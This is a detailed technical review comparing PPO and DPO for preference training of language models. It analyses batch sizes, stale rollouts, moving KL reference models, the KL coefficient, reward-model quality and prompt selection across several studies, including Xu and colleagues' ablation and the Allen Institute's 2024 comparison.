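The two studies are compatible once we distinguish the two batch sizes. Xu and colleagues put more responses into each gradient step, which reduces noise. In the second row, Ivison and colleagues took more steps on each set of responses, which adds staleness without changing the noise. They kept the update batch small partly because memory was limited and training needed about 900 steps to converge. One pass over their 60,908 prompts gives about 950 steps of 64 responses, but only about 120 steps of 512.

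Their table is weaker evidence on the value of a larger update batch. Doubling it in the third row, without reducing staleness, left the score at 61.1. The fourth row has both a larger update batch and fresher responses, so either could explain the partial recovery. The differences are also small. The paper's main comparison reports 62.2 for the same setup as the first row, an unexplained half-point discrepancy that is almost as large as the 0.6-point loss from the larger rollout batch.

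Staleness did much more damage before Ivison and colleagues changed their code. Most PPO implementations compute the old token probabilities and the value model's predictions once for a whole rollout batch. With eight steps per batch, the later steps relied on predictions from an outdated value model. Training became severely unstable because the value model didn't learn fast enough to provide reliable advantages. The team fixed this by recomputing both quantities before each step. As a side effect, the probability ratio starts at 1 in every step, so the clip no longer limits how far the policy moves from the one that wrote the responses.

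### Later tests of stale responses and learning rates

*Magistral* separates the effects of the two batch sizes more cleanly. Mistral trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO. When the rollout and update batches were the same size and large enough, the size made little difference to how much the model learned from a given number of prompts. When Mistral kept the rollout batch at 8,192 and shrank only the update batch, performance dropped once there were more than two update steps per rollout batch. Performance was worse than when both batches were shrunk to the same smaller size, so the drop came from stale rollouts and not from noisy gradients.

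Two other studies also found worse results when the rollout batch was larger relative to the update batch. *TROLL* (2025) proposes a replacement for PPO's clip and tests it by enlarging the rollout batch from 256 to 2,048 while keeping the update batch fixed. Performance declined slightly with each doubling under the ordinary clip but stayed stable with the replacement. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), a run with a rollout batch of 512 and an update batch of 32 got worse on validation problems, while a run with 64 for both trained steadily. This comparison is less controlled because the stable run also had twice as many responses in each step.

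Stale responses can still be useful, though. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) generated one fixed set of responses and trained on it with different update batch sizes. A batch of 32 gave the most updates and the stalest training, but it scored best, averaging 44.2% on mathematics benchmarks compared with 41.9% for a batch of 256. The extra updates helped more than the staleness hurt. However, the paper studied a variant of GRPO built for reusing responses, and it still found occasional new ones important. An ordinary PPO run may tolerate much less reuse. Ivison and colleagues found that several passes over each batch destabilized theirs.

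The learning rate offers another explanation for the poor results of small batches. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a Tencent model with PPO on mathematics, science and logic, taking a single gradient step per rollout batch. They varied the batch size $B$ and scaled the learning rate $\eta$ with its square root:

$$\eta(B)=\eta_0\sqrt{B/B_0}.$$

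Starting from a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ at a batch size of 512, the rule gives 2 × 10⁻⁶ at 2,048. Models trained with batch sizes from 256 to 2,048 learned about equally well from the same number of responses, and the run at 4,096 was the only exception. In a separate GRPO experiment, the model needed 67% more responses to reach the target score when the batch size was doubled without adjusting the learning rate. Larger batches therefore didn't help these models learn more from each response.

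Xu and colleagues list a single learning rate for the policy, 10⁻⁵, which is ten times the rate Ivison and colleagues used. If 10⁻⁵ was right for their update batch of 128, the square-root rule gives about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ for a baseline with 16 responses per step. A baseline that kept the higher rate would then have taken steps nearly three times too large, and the small batch might have done much better with a lower rate. This is a conjecture, since Li and colleagues tested no PPO batch below 256. It would also help explain why Ivison and colleagues, with their lower rate, succeeded with a batch of 64.

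### A reference model that follows the policy

In the last step of their ablation, Xu and colleagues replaced the frozen reference model with a running average of the policy:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\eta\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+(1-\eta)\,\theta,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights and $\eta$ is now an averaging coefficient slightly below 1. They argue that a frozen reference can hold the policy too close to the starting model, which hurts on hard tasks.

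Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, analyze how such an update affects the penalty. Let $\delta=\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}$ be the lag between the policy and the reference model. For small lags,

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\delta,$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the model's output is to changes in its weights. The penalty depends on the lag, and the distance from the starting model no longer enters into it.

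If the policy moves by the same amount in the same direction at every update and η is 0.99, the moving reference's lag settles at 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100 updates' worth of movement. After 1,000 updates, the policy would be ten times as far from a frozen reference as from the moving one. The penalty grows with the square of the distance, so it would be about 100 times as large with the frozen reference, if the approximation still held at that distance.

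When the policy stops changing, the moving reference catches up and the KL penalty falls to zero, however far the policy is from the starting model. In Zhang and Ba's equations, the policy can therefore settle only where the reward gradient is zero, which is also true without a KL penalty. A moving reference limits how quickly the policy moves away from the starting model, but not how far it can go.

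A moving reference model loosens the KL constraint and so changes PPO's objective, whereas normalization and a larger batch help PPO pursue its original objective. DPO and PPO have the same ideal policy only when both use the same fixed reference, so the gain in the last row of the ablation is not evidence that someone had run PPO badly. The moving reference accounts for 2.1 of the 26.4 points between the baseline and the finished model on introductory problems, and for 3.4 of the 15.6 points on interview problems.

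Xu and colleagues reset iterative DPO's reference to the latest model after each round, so the final comparison with it is less uneven than it might seem. Other researchers have applied a moving reference to DPO directly, in a method called TR-DPO. In Xu and colleagues' dialogue test, ordinary DPO used a fixed reference, but the moving reference added only 0.002 to PPO's score.

Zhang and Ba found a larger benefit from a moving reference on a different task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine, and the moving reference raised GRPO's average accuracy across seven datasets from 31.2% to 34.8%. Their method penalized each token only for its own drift. WARP, which also uses a moving reference but adds the penalty for the whole response to the reward, reached only 10.6%. WARP differs in other ways too, but its penalty is closer to the one in Xu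 and colleagues' PPO, where setting λ and γ to 1 also penalizes each token for the drift of the tokens after it. Zhang and Ba's later result supports moving references in general, but it doesn't replicate the gain on APPS.

### The KL coefficient mattered more than the three changes on dialogue

The KL penalty limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes, but if its coefficient β is too high, the policy can't move far enough to improve. Xu and colleagues tried four values of β. The APPS rows cover all three difficulty levels and use the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama with up to five attempts per problem.

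| Task and method | β = 0 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, PPO | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.718 | 0.629 |
| Dialogue, DPO | – | 0.609 | 0.611 | 0.597 |
| APPS, PPO | 13.0% | 14.1% | 15.1% | 14.9% |
| APPS, DPO | – | 12.6% | 12.0% | 12.3% |

DPO has no result at zero because its loss would then be the same for every policy.

Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered PPO's dialogue score by 0.089, more than seven times the combined gain from normalization, the larger batch and the moving reference. The drop erased nearly half of PPO's improvement over the starting model. PPO's lead over the best DPO score shrank from 0.107 to 0.018, and PPO fell behind iterative DPO. A group that had used 0.2 might well have reported that the methods were about equal. DPO's scores varied by only 0.014 across the three values of β, so DPO was much safer to run without tuning it.

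The table gives one score for each setting and no measure of how much repeated runs vary, so one unlucky run could explain part of the drop at 0.2. Testing values between 0.1 and 0.2 would show whether performance falls gradually or suddenly.

Removing the KL penalty did surprisingly little harm on dialogue but eliminated most of PPO's gain on APPS. The starting model scores about 12.7% on APPS when the three difficulty levels are weighted by their number of problems, so PPO improved by only 0.3 points at β = 0, compared with 2.4 points at β = 0.1. The penalty may have helped by keeping the programs varied, which is useful when only one of five attempts has to be correct. Zhang and Ba needed at least a small penalty to keep training from collapsing when they updated all of a model's weights.

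The effect of β depends on the size of the rewards, so a value from one study can't be assumed to suit another. Doubling every reward changes the ideal policy in the same way as halving β. On APPS, a passing program earned 10 points. With β at 0.2, a log-ratio of 10 against the reference model subtracts 2 points, which leaves most of that reward. Two decent answers in a conversation might differ by only a point or two on a reward model's scale, so the same penalty could cancel the difference. This may be why PPO worked with a β of 0.2 on code but not on dialogue.

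Normalizing the advantages doesn't remove this problem, because each advantage already includes the KL penalty. Normalization rescales the reward and the penalty together, so their balance stays the same. In practice, the reward scale may matter less than the theory implies. Ivison and colleagues left their reward models' scores unnormalized and found PPO quite robust to differences in the scores' range, although the best β still varied with the reward model.

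### Implementation choices outside the ablation

The five PPO implementations in Ivison and colleagues' comparison differ in several choices that Xu and colleagues' ablation didn't test.

| Choice | Quark | Rainier and Crystal | FG-RLHF | AlpacaFarm | Ivison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts the value model from the reward model | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Penalizes unfinished responses | no | no | no | no | yes |
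| Normalizes the reward model's scores | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Whitens the rewards for each token | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Normalizes advantages | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Adjusts β during training | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Clamps the KL penalty | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Samples several responses per prompt | no | no | yes | no | no |

All five normalize advantages, as OpenAI's code did in 2019, so Xu and colleagues' baseline, built on the public library DeepSpeed-Chat, lacked a standard part of PPO. Its 18.0% on introductory problems is therefore a poor guide to how another group's ordinary PPO run would have scored, and most of the recovery came from restoring this common default.

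The value model's starting point could matter nearly as much. If its output layer starts out random, its early predictions are meaningless and distort the advantages until training improves them. A value model that starts from the reward model already separates good responses from bad ones to some extent. Huang and colleagues recommend this because it can greatly improve the first policy updates and reduce the policy's drift. Li and colleagues dealt with the same problem by training only the value model for the first 30 steps.

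On APPS and CodeContest, the reward came from test cases, so there was no reward model from which to initialize the value model. This may help explain why normalization helped so much more on code than on dialogue. Training the value model alone for a while and then repeating the baseline without normalization could test this explanation.

The penalty for unfinished responses probably matters less on code than on dialogue, because an unfinished program usually fails its tests and gets no reward anyway. Ivison and colleagues used the penalty in all their PPO runs and did not report a version without it, so their results can't show how much it contributed.

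Xu and colleagues also normalized the value model's targets, according to their appendix, but the ablation has no row for this. They may have used it in the baseline, or they may have added it together with advantage normalization. If they added the two together, the 20.1-point recovery would be the combined effect of both changes.

Another limitation is that Xu and colleagues added the three settings in only one order, so they report four of the eight possible on/off combinations. If they had enlarged the batch first, that might have recovered much of the lost performance on APPS, and normalization might then have added less. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) found a similar interaction outside language models. Loosening PPO's clipping range to 0.6 did much more harm with a small batch than with a large one. However, the runs had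 equal numbers of updates, so those with larger batches also saw more data.

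## Matching the data and improving the reward model: the 2024 Allen Institute study

Xu and colleagues' largest PPO gains came on code, where test cases supplied the reward. Ivison and colleagues ran a comparison closer to the original dispute, training a general-purpose assistant with DPO and with PPO on the same preference pairs for each of five datasets. PPO's average score across 11 benchmarks was higher for all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. They then gave PPO better reward models and different training prompts to see how much more it could improve.

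### The same pairs for both methods

Both methods started from Tülu 2 13B, the Allen Institute's fine-tuned version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. For PPO, the team trained a reward model of the same size on the pairs that DPO used, then had the policy answer prompts from the same dataset. Of the five datasets, the team cut three to 60,908 pairs each to match the size of a fourth, and the fifth had only 20,465. PPO also learned from responses it generated itself, but it had no more labelled data than DPO.

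The 11 benchmarks fall into six categories, which count equally in the average. TruthfulQA is the only test of truthfulness, so a one-point change there moves the average by 0.17 points. AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with another model's, is one of three tests of instruction following, so a one-point change there moves the average by 0.06. None of the benchmarks uses human preference judgments. The results therefore show what the models could do after preference training, whereas the 2023 DPO paper mostly measured how often a judge preferred its models' answers.

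The table gives the average score for each method, then PPO's lead or deficit in each category.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | −0.2 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | −0.2 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 |
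| Helpful and Harmless | 57.8 | 57.9 | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | −0.4 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +0.7 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 |
| Mean difference | | +0.7 | −0.1 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 |

PPO's mean gain of 2.3 points over DPO in safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare answers from two models. Training on their choices lowered the starting model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, PPO averaged slightly lower than DPO on safety. Without the safety category, DPO would have led PPO on Chatbot Arena by 0.9 points.

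The reasoning gain also depends on one dataset, Nectar. Only in coding did PPO lead on all five datasets, but much of that lead came from DPO lowering the score. The starting model scored 45.1 on coding. On average across the five datasets, PPO raised this by 1.3 points and DPO lowered it by 1.6.

On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the responses, PPO models led DPO models by an average of 3.4 points. They also tended to do better on AlpacaEval 1, yet their lead across the whole instruction-following category was only 0.1 points. They must therefore have scored about three points or more lower on IFEval, the third test in the category, which uses a program to check whether responses obey precise instructions such as a minimum word count.

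UltraFeedback provides the strongest evidence for PPO. Both methods performed best with this dataset, and PPO's lead was spread over five of the six categories. The comparison was also fair to both methods, because the team had used UltraFeedback and the Helpful and Harmless data to choose settings for each.

Cutting the datasets to equal size made the comparison fair, but it also removed data that DPO could have used. In a separate experiment, Ivison and colleagues trained DPO on much larger versions of three of the datasets.

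| Preference data | DPO, 60,908 pairs | PPO, 60,908 pairs | DPO, larger set | Size of larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 57.8 | 500,000 |
| Helpful and Harmless | 57.8 | 57.9 | 58.1 | 158,530 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 59.2 | 180,099 |

In each case, giving DPO more pairs helped more than switching to PPO. PPO might have improved too with a reward model trained on the larger sets, but the team lacked the computing resources to run PPO on them. A developer who has enough computing power to run DPO on all the available pairs, but PPO on only some of them, may do better with DPO.

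### Four reward models and four policies

If PPO's advantage came from its reward model, a better reward model should have widened the lead. Ivison and colleagues tried two improvements, training reward models with 70 billion parameters instead of 13 billion and replacing the UltraFeedback pairs with a mixture of about 260,000 pairs from six datasets.

The researchers first tested each reward model without training a policy. RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, so guessing would score about 50%. In the best-of-16 test, the starting model wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model picked one. The researchers then trained a policy with PPO against each reward model, using UltraFeedback prompts every time. The starting model scored 46.0% on GSM8k, a set of grade-school math problems.

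| Reward model | RewardBench | Average gain, best-of-16 | GSM8k, best-of-16 | GSM8k, PPO policy | AlpacaEval 2, PPO policy | Average of all tests, PPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 60.5% | 53.0% | 26.1% | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | +7.3 | 60.5% | 51.0% | 25.7% | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 67.0% | 58.0% | 26.7% | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | +9.5 | 67.5% | 51.5% | 31.6% | 61.8 |

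Even with the smallest and least accurate reward model, PPO scored 1.2 points higher than DPO's 61.0. The larger UltraFeedback reward model raised the lead to 1.8 points, PPO's best, so two-thirds of that lead was present without a better reward model. Most of the 0.6-point increase came from GSM8k, where a five-point gain adds about 0.4 points to the overall average.

The algorithm also doesn't account for all of the last third. The 70-billion-parameter reward model was trained on the same pairs, but it started from a much larger language model, and some of the information in that model could reach the policy through the scores. DPO had no comparable help from a larger model in this test.

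The reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the weakest of the four policies. The 0.6-point shortfall could be noise, since the paper reports two averages half a point apart for the same basic setup. Still, raising the RewardBench score by almost 19 points brought no visible benefit.

### Why the three measures disagree

Best-of-16 uses the reward model to pick among answers to the test questions themselves, while PPO uses it to score answers to the training prompts, so the policy must generalize from those prompts to the test. The 70-billion-parameter mixture reward model was the best of the four at picking correct GSM8k answers, at 67.5%, but the policy trained with it solved only 51.5%. UltraFeedback's general prompts evidently gave PPO little chance to use the reward model's ability to recognize correct mathematics.

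Accuracy also depends on whose responses the reward model ranks. Benchmarks use responses from a range of models, whereas PPO needs scores for the current policy's responses. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on different mixtures of the two kinds. The model trained on none of the policy's responses correctly ranked 76% of UltraFeedback pairs but only 59% of pairs written by the policy. The model trained only on the policy's responses correctly ranked 63% of UltraFeedback pairs and 66% of the policy's pairs. Reward models that ranked other models' responses well but the policy's responses badly worked poorly for training.

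Even a perfect ranking can be a poor guide if the scores are too close together. Suppose a policy is equally likely to give a good answer or a bad one. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both would choose the same answer in best-of-2. But the variance of the reward is 0.16 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second, so the second reward model gives the policy much less reason to change. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

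$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{start}}}\,r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the policy before training. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this lower bound ten times as long.

The study checked this with RLOO, the simpler relative of PPO, on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. A separate reward model supplied the "true" reward. The study also used a modified version of that reward model, which ranked every pair correctly but gave them scores that were closer together. Training with this version raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. The study normalized rewards to a common scale, so the difference didn't come from one model using larger numbers.

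Some mistakes in a reward model do more harm than others. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified policy in which the pressure to make a response more likely is its current probability times its advantage. For a mediocre answer with probability 0.3 and advantage 0.2, that pressure is 0.06. For an excellent but rare answer with probability 0.01 and advantage 0.8, it is only 0.008. The policy can therefore settle on the mediocre answer for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score can speed up learning, although a benchmark would count the low score as an error.

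Shang and colleagues used this idea to build accuracy measures that weight errors by how harmful they are. These measures usually predicted the quality of the trained policy better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak. A weak correlation makes it hard to choose a reward model without running PPO.

A reward model can also choose the better response for an unsound reason. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two reward models that write out a justification before choosing. The two models scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks, but a policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even though its reward kept rising. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices rested on unsound reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. In one example, the model prefers a sympathetic reply because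 it uses bullet points. A policy trained on that signal could learn to write bullet points without any sympathy. The two reward models differ in other ways too, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the unsound reasons caused the collapse.

The most direct follow-up also came from the Allen Institute. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark for reward models and tested 113 of them. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results. The relationship was different for PPO, which they ran with 17 reward models on Tülu 3 8B, a newer model that averaged 54.1 across nine tests before preference training.

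| Reward models used for PPO | Benchmark score | Average of PPO policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nine built from Tülu 3, trained on similar prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three weak ones built from Tülu 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two built from Tülu 3, trained on different prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built from Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

A bad reward model ruined the policy, but above a certain level a higher benchmark score made almost no difference. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. The reward model with the highest benchmark score also had the top best-of-16 result, but PPO with it barely improved on the starting model. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the reward model and the policy having different origins. That can't explain the disappointing 2024 results, because all four of those reward models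 came from the Tülu 2 family, but those results do fit the pattern of higher benchmark scores making little difference above a certain level.

### Why a larger reward model tolerates a lower β

The KL penalty limits how far a policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes. Under the formula for the ideal policy, overrating a response by an amount $e$ multiplies its probability, relative to an equally good response, by

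$$\exp(e/\beta).$$

An error of 0.1 makes the overrated response about 7.4 times too likely when β is 0.05, and about 22 times too likely when β is 0.0325. At the lower β, the error would have to shrink to 0.065 to bring the factor back to 7.4. A more reliable reward model can therefore let the policy move further from its starting point without more distortion.

Ivison and colleagues found this pattern when they varied β. As β decreased, the average score fell sharply with the 13-billion-parameter reward model but less with the 70-billion-parameter one, whose best score was higher and came at a lower β. They used a β of 0.05 with the smaller reward models and 0.0325 with the larger ones. Comparing them all at 0.05 would have understated what the larger model could do.

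Unlike the overall average, AlpacaEval 2 scores were highest at the lowest β shown. GPT-4 both labeled UltraFeedback and judges AlpacaEval 2, so a policy that optimizes harder against those labels scores higher with that judge. Its math performance fell at the same time. Longer training had a similar effect. Over three passes through the prompts, AlpacaEval 2 scores kept improving, while GSM8k peaked after one pass and IFEval after half a pass. A team that checked only AlpacaEval 2 would have chosen a lower β and longer training, and ended up with a worse general assistant.

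Even with a better reward model, training has to stop before the policy gets worse. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares policies trained with a specially trained reward model and with an off-the-shelf one, all with 4 billion parameters. A common evaluator gave the policies Elo ratings. Among the reward models that reason before they score, the policy trained with the specially trained one peaked at 802.8, compared with 542.3 for the off-the-shelf one. But by step 460 the first policy had dropped to 501.5, even though its score from its own reward model had kept rising. A comparison at that step alone would have made the off-the-shelf reward model look better.

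### Choosing the prompts

Unlike DPO on fixed pairs, PPO can train on prompts without labelled responses. Ivison and colleagues tested this on mathematics with three sets of up to 20,000 prompts: questions from the GSM8k training set, mathematical questions from several sources, and random UltraFeedback prompts.

Trained on the GSM8k questions without their answers, and with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the best policy solved 62% of the test problems, 16 points more than the starting model. It showed much of the skill seen in best-of-16 but not in the earlier PPO policies. The 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model gave worse results on either set of mathematical prompts than on UltraFeedback prompts, perhaps because it scored answers to unfamiliar questions inaccurately.

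This is an advantage over DPO on fixed pairs, but less clearly one over iterative DPO, which could use the same prompts and which Ivison and colleagues didn't test. The gain is also specific to the benchmark, because the training questions closely resembled the benchmark's questions.

The team then tried to improve the assistant's overall performance. They used a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model to find 20,000 mathematical and 20,000 coding prompts, mixed them with UltraFeedback's, and drew 60,908 from the pool. The average score fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with all four reward models. With the 13-billion-parameter mixture reward model, it fell to 60.9, the only case on Tülu 2 13B in which PPO scored below the best DPO model (61.0). UltraFeedback already covers a wide range of tasks, so adding mathematics and code may mainly have displaced other useful prompts.

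### Llama 3 and Tülu 3

Ivison and colleagues repeated the comparison with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which they first fine-tuned on Tülu 2's data. They kept the same settings for DPO and PPO.

| Training after fine-tuning | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Instruction following | Average of all six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 58.6 | 56.4 | 59.2 | 42.6 | 61.3 |
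| DPO | 56.2 | 55.6 | 71.4 | 50.4 | 64.1 |
| PPO, 8B reward model | 57.0 | 55.9 | 69.6 | 56.0 | 64.9 |
| PPO, 70B reward model | 60.8 | 55.0 | 72.8 | 55.8 | 65.8 |
| PPO, 70B reward model, mixed prompts | 40.6 | 48.2 | 62.4 | 53.0 | 58.9 |

PPO led DPO by 0.8 points with the small reward model and 1.7 with the large one, similar to its leads of 1.2 and 1.8 on Llama 2. But the lead came from different categories. With the small reward model, PPO was 5.6 points ahead in instruction following and slightly behind DPO across the other five categories. The two methods were almost level in coding, which had been PPO's most consistent strength on Llama 2.

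The paper's text lists "DPO performing better than PPO" among the trends that Llama 3 shared with the earlier experiments. This is almost certainly a slip, because the paper's table shows PPO ahead on Llama 3, and PPO was also ahead in the earlier experiments.

Mixed prompts lowered performance by 6.9 points on Llama 3, compared with 0.4 on Llama 2 with the same kind of reward model. Llama 3's reasoning score fell by 20 points, and the model ended up worse than it had been before preference training. The paper reports only that mixed prompts didn't improve performance. A drop this large looks more like a failed training run than the effect of a slightly worse mixture of prompts, but one run isn't enough to tell. The result does show that PPO settings that work on one model can fail on another.

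PPO's 2024 lead over DPO nearly disappeared in later experiments on Tülu 3, the institute's next model. A DPO model trained on the same preference data as most of the reward models scored 60.3. Of the nine PPO runs with well-matched reward models, two scored higher, one tied and six scored lower. The best was ahead by only 0.4 points, even though Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint across various PPO settings. They were studying reward models and took the DPO model from an existing release, so this wasn't a controlled comparison of the two methods.

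### The choice of data mattered more than the choice of method

The abstract of the 2024 paper reports improvements of up to 8 points from high-quality preference data and up to 2.5 points in mathematics from PPO. These figures have different baselines. The 8 points are a gain over the starting model in instruction following and truthfulness, the categories that improved most, while the 2.5 points are a gain over another trained model.

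In the data-matched results, changing the dataset moved the average by up to 6.3 points under both DPO and PPO, while switching methods on the same dataset moved it by at most 1.2. Chatbot Arena's poor safety results inflate the data effect, but without that dataset the range is still 4.3 points for DPO and 4.9 for PPO. The five datasets also ranked in the same order under both methods, so a developer could choose the data using DPO, which takes less compute, before deciding whether to run PPO.

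Small changes in labelling could matter as much as the choice of algorithm. UltraFeedback rates each response on several qualities and also gives it an overall score. When Ivison and colleagues chose the preferred response by the average of the separate ratings instead of the overall score, DPO's score rose from 60.3 to 61.0. This 0.7-point gain equals PPO's average lead over DPO.

The number of pairs in a dataset was a poor predictor of how much it helped. HelpSteer, another dataset with separate ratings, has 9,270 pairs and brought DPO to 58.0, while the full Helpful and Harmless dataset is 17 times larger and brought it to 58.1. The quality of the responses also mattered little. With 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs, DPO scored 57.3 when all the responses came from strong models, 58.1 when they came from middling models and 57.5 when they came from weak ones. The accuracy of the comparisons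 seems to have mattered more than the quality of the responses.

The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) repeats the point about data but misreports the comparison between DPO and PPO. It cites Ivison and colleagues as showing that DPO can match PPO when the preference data is of high quality. In their results, DPO came closest to PPO on the Helpful and Harmless data, which was the third best of the five datasets. On UltraFeedback, the best dataset, PPO led by 1.2 points, which tied its largest lead in the comparison.

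## Whether the cause is PPO's settings or DPO's fixed data

Ivison and colleagues used the same preference pairs for DPO and PPO, but the PPO model also learned from new responses it generated throughout training. That difference alone may explain why PPO won, whatever its settings. Controlled studies support part of this explanation. With the loss function held constant, models usually learn more from fresh responses than from fixed ones, and DPO often does about as well as PPO or similar methods when it also trains on fresh responses. But bad settings can still hurt PPO even with fresh responses. On APPS, Xu and colleagues' baseline PPO model trained on programs it had generated itself and still ended up 20 points below its starting model.

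### A theorem about what each method can learn

Xu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect problems with fixed data. They prove that the policies PPO can produce are a proper subset of those that minimize the DPO loss, so minimizing the DPO loss can also lead to policies that PPO cannot produce.

The proof reuses the formulas from the DPO derivation. A policy's DPO loss equals the reward-model loss of the reward that the policy implies, so the two losses have the same minimum. PPO's solution is the ideal policy for a reward model that has reached this minimum. Its DPO loss equals that reward model's loss, so it minimizes the DPO loss as well. DPO is therefore still subject to reward-model errors, even though it doesn't train a reward model. If PPO can exploit a reward model trained on the pairs, some minimizer of the DPO loss has the same fault.

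To show that DPO has extra solutions, Xu and colleagues use an example with three possible responses and a single preference pair, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimizes the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is

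$$\log\Big(1+\Big(\frac{b}{a}\Big)^{\beta}\Big).$$

This is zero whenever $b$ is zero and $a$ is not. Because $y_3$ doesn't appear in the loss, a policy can give it 90% of the probability without any penalty. PPO can't do this, because its ideal policy multiplies each reference probability by an exponential, so a response with zero reference probability stays at zero.

The example depends on that zero probability, which a language model's softmax never produces in exact arithmetic. Suppose instead that the reference model gives $y_3$ a probability of one in a million and β is 0.1. A reward model that scored $y_3$ about 1.5 points above $y_1$ would lead PPO to give $y_3$ the same 90%, and nothing in the data would contradict that score. If the reference model gives every response some probability and the reward model can take any form, DPO and PPO have the same set of possible solutions.

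The proof also assumes exact optimization. With β at 0.1, reducing the loss to 0.01 requires making $y_2$ about 10²⁰ times less likely than $y_1$, and no finite amount of training reduces it to zero. The theorem also doesn't determine which of the many solutions training will find. If each response had its own adjustable score, the DPO gradient would raise the score of $y_1$, lower that of $y_2$ and leave that of $y_3$ unchanged. Starting from probabilities of 49.5%, 49.5% and 1%, moving the first two scores by 2 each would cut the probability of $y_3$ to about 0.3%, so training would move away from the bad policy even though that policy minimizes the loss. In a real model, though, responses share weights, so an update on one pair can also raise the probability of a response outside it.

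Xu and colleagues' small simulation is more informative because it involved training. They used eight prompts, eight responses and preference pairs that covered only some of the possibilities. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model made similar mistakes, but PPO still learned the right policy. They attribute this to the KL penalty, which PPO applies to every response the policy generates, including those nobody labelled, whereas DPO computes its loss only on responses in the dataset.

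### Changing the starting model

If fixed data is the problem, DPO should do worst when that data least resembles the model's own output. Xu and colleagues tested this on APPS by starting from two versions of the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama. One had only been pretrained, and the other had also undergone supervised fine-tuning, which brought its output closer to the preference data. The scores are averages over all difficulty levels, with up to five attempts per problem.

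| Starting and reference model | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 0.24% | 13.8% | 13.6 points |
| Fine-tuned | 12.8% | 15.1% | 2.3 points |

A better-matched starting model removed more than four-fifths of PPO's lead. The remaining lead still matters because DPO barely improved on the fine-tuned model, so the lead is nearly all of PPO's improvement over that model. In their test of different β values, Xu and colleagues report 12.0% for what appears to be the same DPO run. That figure would put DPO slightly below its starting model and PPO's lead at 3.1 points.

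The 0.24% is a collapse, much like DPO's zero on CodeContest. The pretrained model solved about 8.5% of the problems when its prompt included worked examples, so DPO seems to have destroyed an ability the model already had. When all of a model's own programs failed, Xu and colleagues used solutions from the dataset, which may have contributed to the collapse. A weaker model fails more often, so more of its training pairs would contain a program unlike those it writes.

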